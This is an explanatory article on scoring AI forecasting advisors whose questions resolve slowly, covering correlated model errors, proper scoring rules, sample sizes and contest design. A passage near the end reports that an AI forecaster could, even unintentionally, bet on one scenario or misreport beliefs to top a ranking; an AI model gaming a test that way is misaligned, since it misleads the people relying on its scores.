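# Verifiable forecasting track records for AI advisors when outcomes resolve slowly

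## What must an AI advisor's track record show, and why do slow outcomes make it hard?

A track record is the complete set of forecasts a forecaster has made, with their dates, outcomes and scores. It is the usual evidence for deciding how far to rely on a forecaster. In the past few years companies have built AI forecasting systems, which combine a language model with the prompts, search tools and averaging that turn a question into a probability. On questions that settle within weeks or months, the best systems now come close to the best people. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots, but by a margin too small to distinguish from chance. Users also ask these systems about events ten or twenty years off. No AI system has a track record on such questions, because none has existed long enough.

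Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried one such question in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). The philanthropic fund Intercept had recently announced a $500 million effort against colds and flu, and he asked how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. A system from the company FutureSearch took five minutes and $8 of credit, cited 212 sources and answered 7%. It sensibly reasoned that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that the fund's own timetable leaves little slack, and that few people may bother with a regular nasal spray against a mild illness. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster, someone who has ranked at the top of forecasting tournaments, said 5 to 10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the question.

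### What the agreement is worth

Three forecasters could give similar numbers because they are all right or because they have all made the same mistake. Comparing forecasters helps to tell these cases apart only if they tend to make different mistakes, but AI forecasting systems mostly start from the same few commercial models and search the same web.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) uses an old identity to make this point exact. A forecast's error is the difference between its probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The squared error of an average of several forecasts equals their mean squared error minus their variance. For forecasts of 7% and 8.8%, the variance is 0.009 squared, or about 0.00008, so averaging the two systems gains almost nothing, however the question about the common cold resolves.

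The same researchers, at the forecasting company Mantic, compared five systems built on different models, using 113 questions from one tournament. They looked for the best combination of five forecasts, then removed one model at a time. Removing Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because each largely duplicated the other. Grok 4 ranked only third in individual accuracy, but it improved the combination because its forecasts differed from the others. The sample is small and the paper gives no error bars, so the order of these effects deserves more weight than their exact sizes.

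Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of older, GPT-4o-generation models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 resolved questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people in a crowd. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because every error is measured from the same outcome, and even two perfect forecasters would be surprised by the same events. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by taking only the multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and measuring how often they chose the same wrong answer. They did so more often when they shared a developer or base architecture, and when they were individually more accurate. If that holds for forecasting, agreement between AI systems will become less informative to a user as the systems improve.

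Agreement with human forecasters is also an unreliable check. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, recalls that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, within the year. AI has since solved one. A single miss like this proves little, because events with a true chance of 5% happen one time in twenty. But Alexander complains that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

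### From advice to forecasts

A donor reading about Intercept wants to know whether to give it money. The advice "fund this project" rests on forecasts but is not itself a forecast, because it will never turn out true or false. The targets in Intercept's *Ending respiratory infections* are specific enough to write some of those forecasts down.

| What the advice assumes | A question that would test it | When an answer could come |
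|---|---|---|
| Candidates get through testing | Has a product backed by the fund reported data from a Phase 2 trial, the middle stage of drug testing? | About 2030 |
| The products work | Does one of them prevent more than 75% of symptomatic respiratory infections? | Probably the 2030s |
| People use them | Does uptake reach 60%? | After approval |
| Infections fall | Has the US rate halved? | 2040 |
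| The fund made the difference | Would the rate have fallen as far without it? | Nobody will observe this directly |
| The result is worth the money | Is it better than the other things $500 million could buy? | No outcome settles this |

The last row is a value judgement. Intercept observes that health funders tend to favour diseases that kill many people over those that kill fewer but cause an enormous total burden. Two donors could accept every probability in the table and still disagree about that preference. The fund also lists benefits that it calls harder to quantify, such as winters in which a child's cold does not disrupt a whole household's work. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* proposes a similar division of labour for elections, in which an AI describes what each candidate's term would probably look like and the voter chooses between them.

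A project can be worth funding even if an advisor gives it a low probability of success. Intercept estimates that respiratory infections cause roughly $600 billion a year in lost productivity worldwide, so a project with a few percent chance of preventing a good part of that loss might be a bargain.

A track record can cover the forecasts in such a table but not the judgement. The two are not fully separate, because choosing which forecasts to report is itself a judgement. FutureSearch ended its answer by suggesting a less demanding question, whether infections would fall by 25% by 2035. A donor who saw only that probability might get a different impression from one who saw only the 7%, even if both numbers were sound.

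### Calibration, discrimination and horizon

A question resolves when its written rule settles the outcome. The horizon is the time between making a forecast and the resolution of its question. For the question about halving colds, it is about fourteen years. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. The table shows ten invented questions and three invented forecasters.

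| Question | Horizon | A | B | C | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu admissions exceed last winter's | 3 months | 80% | 50% | 99% | Yes |
| A cold spray enters Phase 2 trials | 6 months | 80% | 50% | 99% | Yes |
| Every school in a district gets air filters | 9 months | 80% | 50% | 99% | No |
| A regulator approves a new flu vaccine | 12 months | 80% | 50% | 99% | Yes |
| The health budget rises | 12 months | 80% | 50% | 99% | Yes |
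| A new virus variant becomes dominant | 3 months | 20% | 50% | 1% | Yes |
| An antiviral company goes bankrupt | 6 months | 20% | 50% | 1% | No |
| A vaccine trial stops early over safety | 12 months | 20% | 50% | 1% | No |
| Parliament passes an indoor-air law | 24 months | 20% | 50% | 1% | No |
| Sick days fall by a tenth | 24 months | 20% | 50% | 1% | No |

Forecaster A is calibrated because four of the five events given an 80% chance happened, as did one of the five given 20%. A also discriminates, with an average probability of 68% on the events that happened and 32% on those that didn't. B gave all ten events a 50% chance and half of them happened, so B is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate at all. C sorts the questions exactly as A does but is badly overconfident, since one in five of the events C called nearly certain didn't happen. Scoring formulas combine calibration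 and discrimination in a single number.

An advisor needs both. Suppose that 8% of ambitious health projects reach their goals. A system that answered 8% for every project would be calibrated but would not help a donor choose among them. The answers of 7% and 8.8% about colds might reflect real knowledge of Intercept's prospects or little more than such a base rate, and we cannot tell which from one question.

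The record also has to be complete. Alexander met a founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. A writer is far more likely to hear about a bot like that than about one that lost its stake. Trading profit is also an uncertain sign of forecasting skill. FutureSearch's chief executive, Dan Schwarz, says in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here* that most AIs making money on Polymarket, another prediction market, do it through market-making, arbitrage or reacting quickly to news.

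### Calibrated trust

The value of a good track record depends on how people respond to it. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See review decades of research on people working with machines and find that people sometimes trust machines too much and sometimes too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a faulty navigation system while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do, overtrust when it exceeds that, and distrust when it falls short.

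For forecasts, calibrated trust can be defined more narrowly as reliance that rises and falls with demonstrated accuracy on questions of the same kind. It is a property of the user, unlike calibration, which is a property of the forecaster. A user could therefore show calibrated trust towards a poor forecaster by mostly ignoring it.

"Of the same kind" corresponds to what Lee and See call functional specificity, meaning that a person trusts a particular function of a machine rather than the machine as a whole. For example, Alexander also asked both systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause into which his own movement has put much of its money and energy. FutureSearch gave it 1% and Preseen 2.2%. Alexander stayed hopeful because he thought such a treaty lay outside the range of questions these systems are good at, and he conceded that this looked bad.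 He may well be right about their limits, but without a record on long-range political questions, nobody can tell whether he is justified in discounting the forecasts or is refusing to hear bad news.

Lee and See distinguish information about a machine's performance (what it has done so far) from information about its process (how it works). The FutureSearch answer included plenty of process information, in its list of reasons and 212 sources, but could not include any performance information on questions with a fourteen-year horizon.

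### What slow outcomes take away

When outcomes are slow, few of an advisor's forecasts have resolved and can be scored. Each question yields a single outcome, so it takes many questions to tell a well-calibrated 70% from a poorly calibrated 60%, as *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) points out. *AI Forecasting Evaluation*, an essay by a builder of forecasting bots, estimates that it takes about 200 questions to reliably separate an ideal forecaster from one whose probabilities are off by 12.5% on average. A system could answer 200 questions about 2040 today, but its answers couldn't be scored for fourteen years.

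By the time a slow outcome is known, the developer will have replaced the model many times. Schwarz argues that a year-long tournament works for people, who change little in a year, but gives an out-of-date picture of AI. FutureSearch published a set of stock rankings in August 2025 that looked very good ten months later, but Schwarz takes this as evidence only about the method the company used when it made them.

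A question can also become impossible to resolve as worded. FutureSearch cautioned in its answer that the United States has no routine, population-wide count of colds and that the pandemic distorted the baseline years, so a true halving might be impossible to demonstrate. Short-term questions can fail too. An expert checked 100 of the questions that Bosse and colleagues had generated, all meant to resolve within about three months, and found that three had no valid answer, one because a government shutdown had stopped the data.

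Developers can avoid waiting for outcomes by running a backtest, in which a system answers already resolved questions as if it were an earlier date. This let FutureSearch rate a new model within 24 hours of its release. But backtests risk leakage, which occurs when information from after that date reaches the system. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites leakage as a reason it does not treat backtests as proof that any bot equals a superforecaster.

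## How is a probability forecast scored?

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed what became the best-known score for probabilities. Weather forecasters had by then argued for more than fifty years about how to grade their work. Brier objected that existing schemes tempted forecasters into "playing the system" instead of saying what they expected to happen.

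The Brier score of a single forecast is (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A record's score is the average over its questions, and lower is better. A record scores 0 if every forecast was certain and right, 1 if every forecast was certain and wrong, and 0.25 if every forecast was 50%. Brier's original version added the squared errors for both outcomes, such as "rain" and "no rain", so his published scores are twice what the modern formula gives.

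### Proper scoring rules

Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has probability q but reports p. With probability q the event happens and the score is (1 − p)². Otherwise the score is p². The expected score is

E[(p − x)²] = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The other term is zero if the report matches the belief and positive otherwise, so an honest report gives the best expected score. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if it has this property, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well.

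A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening therefore expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 from reporting 70%. Reporting 90% instead adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the expected score, for a total of 0.25.

Some intuitive scores are not proper. If the penalty were the distance between the probability and the outcome, a forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%, and so would do best to claim certainty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, found the same problem in weather data. They had 16,015 forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each made from five runs of a weather model, and needed to choose how wide a range of uncertainty to put around the average of the five. Actual errors were about 1.55 times as large as the spread of the runs,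 so the range needed to be wider than that spread. Four proper scores favoured widths between 1.6 and 2.4 times the spread, but a linear score favoured 0.05 times the spread, which amounts to near certainty.

### The logarithmic score and rare disasters

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the other main rule for yes-or-no questions in 1952. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, where ln is the natural logarithm. Many papers drop the minus sign and treat higher as better, but here lower is better for both scores. For a forecaster who believes 70%, the expected scores are:

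| Reported probability | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 100% | 0.30 | Infinite |

Both columns are lowest at 70%, as they must be for proper rules. Forecasts of 50% and 90% are equally bad by the Brier score, but 90% is clearly worse by the logarithmic score. A forecaster who says 100% and is wrong once has an infinitely bad logarithmic average from then on.

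The choice between the rules matters a great deal for rare disasters. Suppose a dam has a 1% chance of failing and an advisor reports 0.1%. This error raises the expected Brier score by (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008, and the expected logarithmic score by 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999), or about 0.014. The two scores have different scales, so it helps to compare these increases with those from a more ordinary error, such as reporting 60% when the true probability is 70%. That error raises the expected Brier score by 0.01 and the expected logarithmic score by about 0.022. Understating the dam's risk tenfold therefore adds less than a hundredth as much as the ordinary error to the expected Brier score, but about two-thirds as much to the expected logarithmic score.

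Gneiting and Raftery describe a result by Schervish that explains the difference. Many people living below the dam might each take some precaution if the reported probability of failure passes a certain threshold, which is low for someone whose precaution costs little compared with the possible loss. Reporting 0.1% instead of 1% misleads only the people whose thresholds lie between those two numbers. A proper score in effect adds up the harm from such bad decisions over all possible thresholds, and the rules differ in how much weight they give each threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives a threshold t the weight 1/(t(1 − t)), which is about 25 times larger at 1% than at 50%.

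Neither rule suits every purpose. An advisor whose main job is to warn of disasters could do it badly with almost no effect on its Brier score, while a single surprise can dominate a logarithmic average. Evaluators can limit this effect by treating any probability below, say, 0.1% as 0.1%, but then the score no longer distinguishes a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-million risk.

There are infinitely many other proper rules. Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that each one corresponds to a convex curve, meaning one that bends upwards, and Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous version of his result. If higher scores are treated as better here, the curve's height at q is the expected score of someone who believes q and reports q. The expected score of someone who believes q but reports p is the height at q of the straight line that touches the curve at p. That line never rises above the curve,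 so misreporting can't raise the expected score. For the Brier score, the curve is −q(1 − q) and the gap between the curve and the line is (p − q)², the same penalty as in the proof above.

### Forecasts of numbers and dates

Many of a donor's questions have numerical answers, such as how far infections will fall or when a product will reach the market. A forecaster can answer with a whole probability distribution, which implies a yes-or-no forecast at every threshold (will infections fall by at most 5%, at most 6%, and so on). The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, adds up the Brier scores at all these thresholds:

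CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1{x ≤ y})² dy

Here F(y) is the stated probability that the quantity will be at most y, x is the quantity's actual value, and 1{x ≤ y} is 1 if x is at most y and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an advisor gives equal chances to infections falling by 10% and by 30%, and they fall by 10%. For every threshold between 10% and 30%, the advisor gave a 50% chance that the fall would be smaller, which earns a Brier score of 0.25. Over 20 percentage points, that adds up to 5. The advisor was certain and right at all other thresholds, so the CRPS is 5 percentage points. For a forecast of a single number, the CRPS is the size of the error, so an advisor who had said 20% would have scored 10. The CRPS also gives credit for near misses, unlike the logarithmic score, which counts only the probability placed on the exact value that occurred.

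Sometimes a forecaster gives only a quantile, such as the year by which a product is 90% likely to have been approved. If the stated quantile is r, its level is α and the actual value is x, the quantile loss is α(x − r) when x is above r and (1 − α)(r − x) when x is below it. For a 90% quantile of 2038, the loss is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 if approval comes in 2040 and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 if it comes in 2033. Each year by which the stated date is too early adds nine times as much loss as each year by which it is too late. A forecaster therefore minimizes expected loss by stating the date that they think approval has a 10% chance of missing, which is their 90% quantile.

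Checking only how often a forecaster's ranges contain the true value can miss bad forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts of a quantity whose volatility kept changing, and compared three ways of producing 95% ranges. All three methods produced ranges that contained the true value about 95% of the time. The method with the narrowest ranges on average achieved this partly by shrinking the range to a single point when uncertainty was highest. On a proper score that combines the width of the range with a penalty for misses, it scored 10.64, compared with 9.55 for a method that used the true quantiles (lower is better).

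### Splitting the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate calibration from discrimination within the Brier score. His method groups all forecasts with the same probability P. If a fraction f of the events in a group happened, the group's average Brier score is (P − f)² + f(1 − f), by the same algebra as in the proof above.

Now average over the groups, weighting each by its number of forecasts. The average of f is the overall base rate b, and the average of f² is b² plus the variance of f between groups. The average of f(1 − f) is therefore b(1 − b) minus that variance, which gives:

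Brier score = b(1 − b) + average of (P − f)² − average of (f − b)²

The first term is the uncertainty of the questions, which doesn't depend on the forecaster. The second is miscalibration and the third is discrimination. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that the last two are also differences between Brier scores. Miscalibration is how much the forecaster would improve their score by replacing each stated probability with how often events given that probability happened. Discrimination is how much better those corrected forecasts would score than a constant forecast of the base rate.

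The three invented forecasters who answered ten health questions in the previous section come out as follows:

| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Miscalibration (added) | Discrimination (subtracted) | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (80% or 20%) | 0.250 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| B (always 50%) | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.69 |
| C (99% or 1%) | 0.250 | 0.036 | 0.090 | 0.196 | 0.93 |

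B always states the base rate, so B's other two terms are zero and its Brier score equals the uncertainty of the questions. Two proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently. C has a better Brier score than B but a worse logarithmic score, because the two rules penalize overconfidence differently.

C's miscalibration is the easier problem to fix. Zhu and Ebert note that statistical correction can in principle always remove miscalibration but cannot add discrimination. Anyone who knew that events C forecasts at 99% happen 80% of the time could correct C's forecasts to match A's. But learning this takes many resolved forecasts of the same kind, which an advisor on slow questions doesn't have.

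Splitting a score into miscalibration and discrimination is unreliable when there are few forecasts. Real forecasts take many different values, so analysts sort them into bins, and with few forecasts per bin the observed frequencies depend mostly on luck. With only one forecast per bin, any forecaster appears to have perfect discrimination. For 27 yearly forecasts of whether the European summer would be warmer than the previous one, Siegert estimated miscalibration at 0.022 using five bins and 0.010 using a smooth correction curve.

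### Scores relative to a reference

A raw score is hard to interpret without knowing the questions. A forecaster who gives the exact true chance every time will average 0.25 on coin flips and 0.0475 on events that are 95% likely. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, provide a real example from 3,000 resolved questions on Polymarket. They gave six older language models only the text of each question, with no search tools, and reported Murphy's split for Claude Opus in two periods:

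| Questions resolved | Uncertainty | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2024 | 0.233 | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.207 |
| From mid-2025 | 0.215 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.193 |

The Brier score was better on the later questions even though the model discriminated less well between them. The later questions had more lopsided outcomes, which lowered the uncertainty term by 0.018, more than the score itself improved.

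A skill score corrects for this by measuring the improvement over a reference forecast. For the Brier score, it is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the reference's score. With the base rate as the reference, Opus had a skill of about 11% in the first period and 10% in the second, so the apparent improvement disappears. This comparison is slightly unfair to the forecaster, because nobody knows the base rate exactly in advance. In an example of Brier's, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale, while a constant forecast of 20%, based on the historical rate, would have scored 0.22.

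The choice of reference can make a forecaster look more skilful. Siegert also scored a weather model's forecasts of average European summer temperatures, which had been rising. The model's skill was about 36% relative to the long-run distribution of temperatures, but about 23% relative to a simple forecast based on the previous summer.

Skill scores are also generally not proper, even when the underlying score is, because they divide by the reference's score, which depends on the outcome. Suppose the reference says 10%, a forecaster believes 30%, and the organisers compute a skill score for each question and average them. If the event doesn't happen, the reference's Brier score is only 0.01, and dividing by it multiplies the forecaster's Brier score by 100. The forecaster would therefore get the best expected score by reporting about 0.5% instead of 30%. The problem is much milder if the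 organisers average the Brier scores first and divide once at the end, and Murphy showed that it shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows.

Subtraction avoids the problem because a forecaster can't change the reference's score. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a test for AI forecasting agents that subtracts the agent's Brier score from that of the market price at the submission deadline. If the market price is 60%, the agent's forecast is 80% and the event happens, the agent's edge is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. If the event doesn't happen, the edge is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28. An agent that copies the market always gets zero. The expected edge is (b − q)² − (p − q)², where b is the market price, p is the agent's probability and q is now the true chance, so the agent gains on average only if its probability is closer to the truth than the market's. This measures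 what an advisor adds to public information. But it requires a market with serious traders, which a question about 2040 may not have.

A peer score compares a forecaster's score with the average score of everyone else who answered the same question. It is still proper for someone who wants the best expected score, though a prize for first place can make it worthwhile to gamble. It also depends on who else took part, so a mediocre forecaster can look excellent in a weak field.

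The simplest way to compare two forecasters is to average the differences between their scores on the questions both answered. Differences in question difficulty then cancel out. Using this method, Li and colleagues found that a larger Qwen model beat a smaller one by 0.024 on the later questions, while Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.1 by 0.009.

If forecasters answered different but overlapping sets of questions, an analyst can estimate each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together. For example, if X beats Z by 0.02 on one set and Z beats Y by 0.01 on another, X should be about 0.03 better than Y, even if X and Y answered no questions in common. This assumes that a forecaster's advantage is the same on all kinds of questions. In the Polymarket data, Opus 4.1 beat Opus 4.6 by only 0.006 on weather but by 0.127 on geopolitics. There were only 34 geopolitical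 questions, so the second gap may be partly luck, but an advantage measured on one topic does not reliably predict the advantage on another.

### Training language models on different scores

Developers also use scoring rules to train forecasting models. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (August 2026) tested whether the choice of proper rule matters. They started from the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B and built 8,041 yes-or-no questions from news events, with horizons of 7 to 90 days. The model saw summaries of news published before each forecast date. They trained it on 7,076 questions and kept the other 965 for the final test.

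In training, the model produced eight answers to each question, each with its own reasoning and probability. A scoring rule rewarded each answer based on the actual outcome. Training then made answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. The researchers trained the model separately with each of five strictly proper rules, keeping the data, the number of steps and the other settings the same. Three were the logarithmic score, the Brier score and the spherical score, which divides the probability p given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²). The other two came from a family of rules that can put extra weight on chosen thresholds. One emphasized low probabilities, and the other emphasized probabilities near 50%.

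| Rule used in training | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Calibration error | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Weighted to low probabilities | 0.1677 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Weighted to near 50% | 0.1731 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No training | 0.1861 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

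Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies when forecasts are grouped into ten bins. Ranking accuracy, a measure of discrimination, is the chance that an event that happened received a higher probability than one that didn't. Random guesses would score 0.5.

Training helped under every scoring rule. About 28.5% of the test events happened, so a constant forecast of that base rate would have had a Brier score of 0.204. Training with the Brier rule raised skill relative to that constant forecast from about 9% to 19%.

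The differences between the rules are less certain, because each row in the table comes from a single training run. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the logarithmic and Brier versions three times each, the small advantage of the Brier-trained models disappeared. Their average Brier score was 0.1662, against 0.1651 for the log-trained models, and average ranking accuracy was identical. The log-trained models were still better calibrated on average, with a calibration error of 0.043 against 0.066, but the worst log-trained model had a larger error than the best Brier-trained one.

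All five rules have the same ideal answer, the true probability, but a model with limited training never reaches it, so what it learns depends on how much its reward differs between imperfect answers. For an event that happened, moving the forecast from 2% to 10% improves the logarithmic score by 1.61, and moving it from 50% to 58% improves the score by 0.15, a ratio of about eleven to one. Under the Brier score, the same moves gain 0.15 and 0.07, or about two to one. Log-trained models therefore get a much larger share of their training signal from confident mistakes, which fits their better calibration. Under the rule weighted towards 50%, answers of 2% and 10% get almost the same reward, which may be why that model stayed nearly as miscalibrated as the untrained one. However, the experiment doesn't isolate this mechanism. The same training settings may have suited some rules better than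 others, and the model trained with the rule weighted towards 50% wrote about seven times as much text per answer as the model trained with the spherical rule.

Brier training and logarithmic training also improved the model in different ways. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to divide each improvement over the untrained version into less bias, less noise and more information. Bias means probabilities that are too high or too low overall, noise is variation unrelated to what happens, and information is variation that tracks it. Brier training added more information, which lowered the untrained model's Brier score by 3.7%, compared with 1.3% for logarithmic training. Logarithmic training removed more noise, which lowered the score by 2.6%, compared with 0.4% for Brier training. This difference held in the repeated runs. It suggests using a log-trained model when someone will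 act on a single answer, and a Brier-trained one when there is time to combine several answers, which removes much of the noise. In the original runs, taking the median of five answers improved the Brier-trained model's score from 0.1648 to 0.1610 and the log-trained model's from 0.1653 to 0.1627.

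## How many resolved forecasts does it take to tell skill from luck?

As in the previous section, an advisor's edge is the market price's Brier score minus the advisor's. Whether or not an advisor has a real edge, it will beat the market on many questions and lose to it on many others. The more the difference in scores varies from question to question, the more resolved forecasts it takes to tell whether the edge is real.

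### From variance to sample size

Let b be the market price, p the advisor's probability, q the true chance of the event and x the outcome (1 or 0). The edge on one question is

(b − x)² − (p − x)² = b² − p² + 2(p − b)x

Only x is uncertain when the advisor answers, and its variance is q(1 − q). Multiplying x by 2(p − b) multiplies its variance by the square of that number, so the variance of the edge is

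4(p − b)² q(1 − q)

If the advisor and the market differ by 15 percentage points on an event with a 50% chance, the standard deviation is 0.15, which is large compared with an average edge of 0.02.

Averaging over n independent questions divides the variance by n. By convention, testers accept a 5% chance of crediting an advisor that has no edge, and ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an edge that is real. The true edge must then be at least 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors, which gives

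n = 2.487² × 4(p − b)² q(1 − q) / edge²

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov put a 15-point disagreement and a 50% chance into this formula. They found that detecting an edge of 0.02 takes about 350 resolved questions and detecting one of 0.01 takes about 1,400.

Halving the edge quadruples the sample here because the disagreement stays at 15 points. The less skilful advisor disagrees with the market by the same amount but is right less often. For an edge of 0.02, the truth lies 94% of the way from the market price to the advisor's number, and for an edge of 0.01 it lies 72% of the way. If the advisor instead always reports the exact true chance, its average edge is (p − b)², so a smaller edge means a smaller disagreement and also less noise. One factor of the edge then cancels from the formula, so halving the edge only doubles the sample.

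| True edge | Questions if the disagreement stays at 15 points | Questions if the advisor is exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 348 | about 310 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 | about 620 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 | about 1,240 |

Real advisors probably fall somewhere between the two columns. Even in the favourable column, skill at forecasting unlikely events takes many questions to show. If an advisor says 5% wherever the market says 8%, and the advisor is exactly right, its edge is only 0.0009, and it would take about 1,300 resolved questions to show it.

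Nechepurenko and Shuvalov suggest scoring only the questions on which an advisor clearly disagrees with the market. This is sound for a well-informed advisor, because the advisor's edge grows with the square of the disagreement, which is faster than the noise grows. They argue that it also shrinks the standard error, but their own variance formula implies the opposite, since noise grows with disagreement.

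### Waiting for ten-year questions

Suppose an advisor makes 20 ten-year forecasts a year from the start of 2027. It makes its 350th in mid-2044, and that forecast resolves in mid-2054. If its edge is 0.01 and the less favourable column applies, its record won't be long enough to tell skill from luck until 2106.

An AI advisor could answer all 350 questions on the first day. If each answer cost $8, as FutureSearch's answer about colds did, the total would be $2,800. The outcomes would all be known by 2037, but they would depend on the same ten years of history, and the formula applies only to independent questions.

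If the edges on any two questions have correlation ρ, the variance of the average edge over n questions is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. With ρ = 0.05 and n = 350, this factor is 18.45, so 350 forecasts provide as much information as about 19 independent ones. The chance of detecting an edge of 0.02 falls from 80% to about 14%. Adding more questions barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent forecasts can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 20.

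The figure of 0.05 is only an illustration, and it refers to the correlation between edges, not between outcomes. Suppose a decade of fast technical progress makes many events more likely together. An advisor that gives all of them higher probabilities than the market does will win or lose on all of them together. If it is above the market on half and below on the other half, its gains and losses from the common cause largely cancel. Correlation therefore weakens a track record as evidence of skill most when the advisor's forecasts rest on one big idea, such as the belief that everyone underestimates AI.

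### How rankings mislead

Luck can also distort rankings. *AI Forecasting Evaluation* cites a simulation by the forecasting platform Metaculus in which a perfect forecaster lost to a middling one about 8% of the time, even with only two entrants and 100 questions.

With many entrants, luck is almost certain to produce an impressive winner. If 100 advisors with no real edge each disagree with the market by 15 points on 350 even-odds questions, independently of each other, each one's measured average edge has a standard error of 0.008. The best of the 100 averages will typically be about 2.5 standard errors above zero, at 0.02, which is the edge the test was meant to detect. About five of the 100 will pass the test. To keep the chance of any false success at 5%, the organisers must lower each entrant's chance of passing by luck to 0.05%, which raises the number of questions needed from about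 350 to about 960. They could instead ignore the winner's score and retest the winner on fresh questions, but with ten-year questions this would take another decade.

The other danger is a bet on a single scenario. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in September 2024 that has to forecast American political and economic events in 2025, such as whether the government will resume collecting student loan payments. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election. A good forecaster averages each probability over both results, but one who wants to top the ranking should pick a winner and answer every question as if that candidate had won.

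As an invented example, suppose the election is a toss-up and each of 100 events has an 80% chance under one president and 20% under the other. The honest forecaster says 50% throughout and scores 0.25. The gambler says 80% throughout and scores 0.16 on average if the guess about the election is right and 0.52 if it is wrong. The gambler's overall average is 0.34, much worse than the honest forecaster's score, but the gambler still wins half the time. When that happens, a test that treated the 100 questions as independent would put the gambler's lead at nearly four standard errors.

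Some forecasters try to win the contest rather than make each answer as accurate as possible. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who set out to "maximize my probability of winning." An AI system could do the same unintentionally. If developers enter many models with different biases, the one whose bias happens to match events will come top. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models bet consistently enough on one scenario for this to happen.

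Their remedy is to test over several separate periods. Both the forecast dates and the resolution dates have to differ between periods, so that the 2024 election affects only one of them. This works well for questions that resolve in months, but for ten-year questions, three periods that don't overlap take thirty years.

### Contests that reward honesty

A prize for first place can lead forecasters to misreport their beliefs, even under a proper scoring rule, which rewards honesty. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of one forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance and another who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster thinks is 20% likely. By reporting 95% instead, the first forecaster wins if the event happens, which they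 think is 80% likely.

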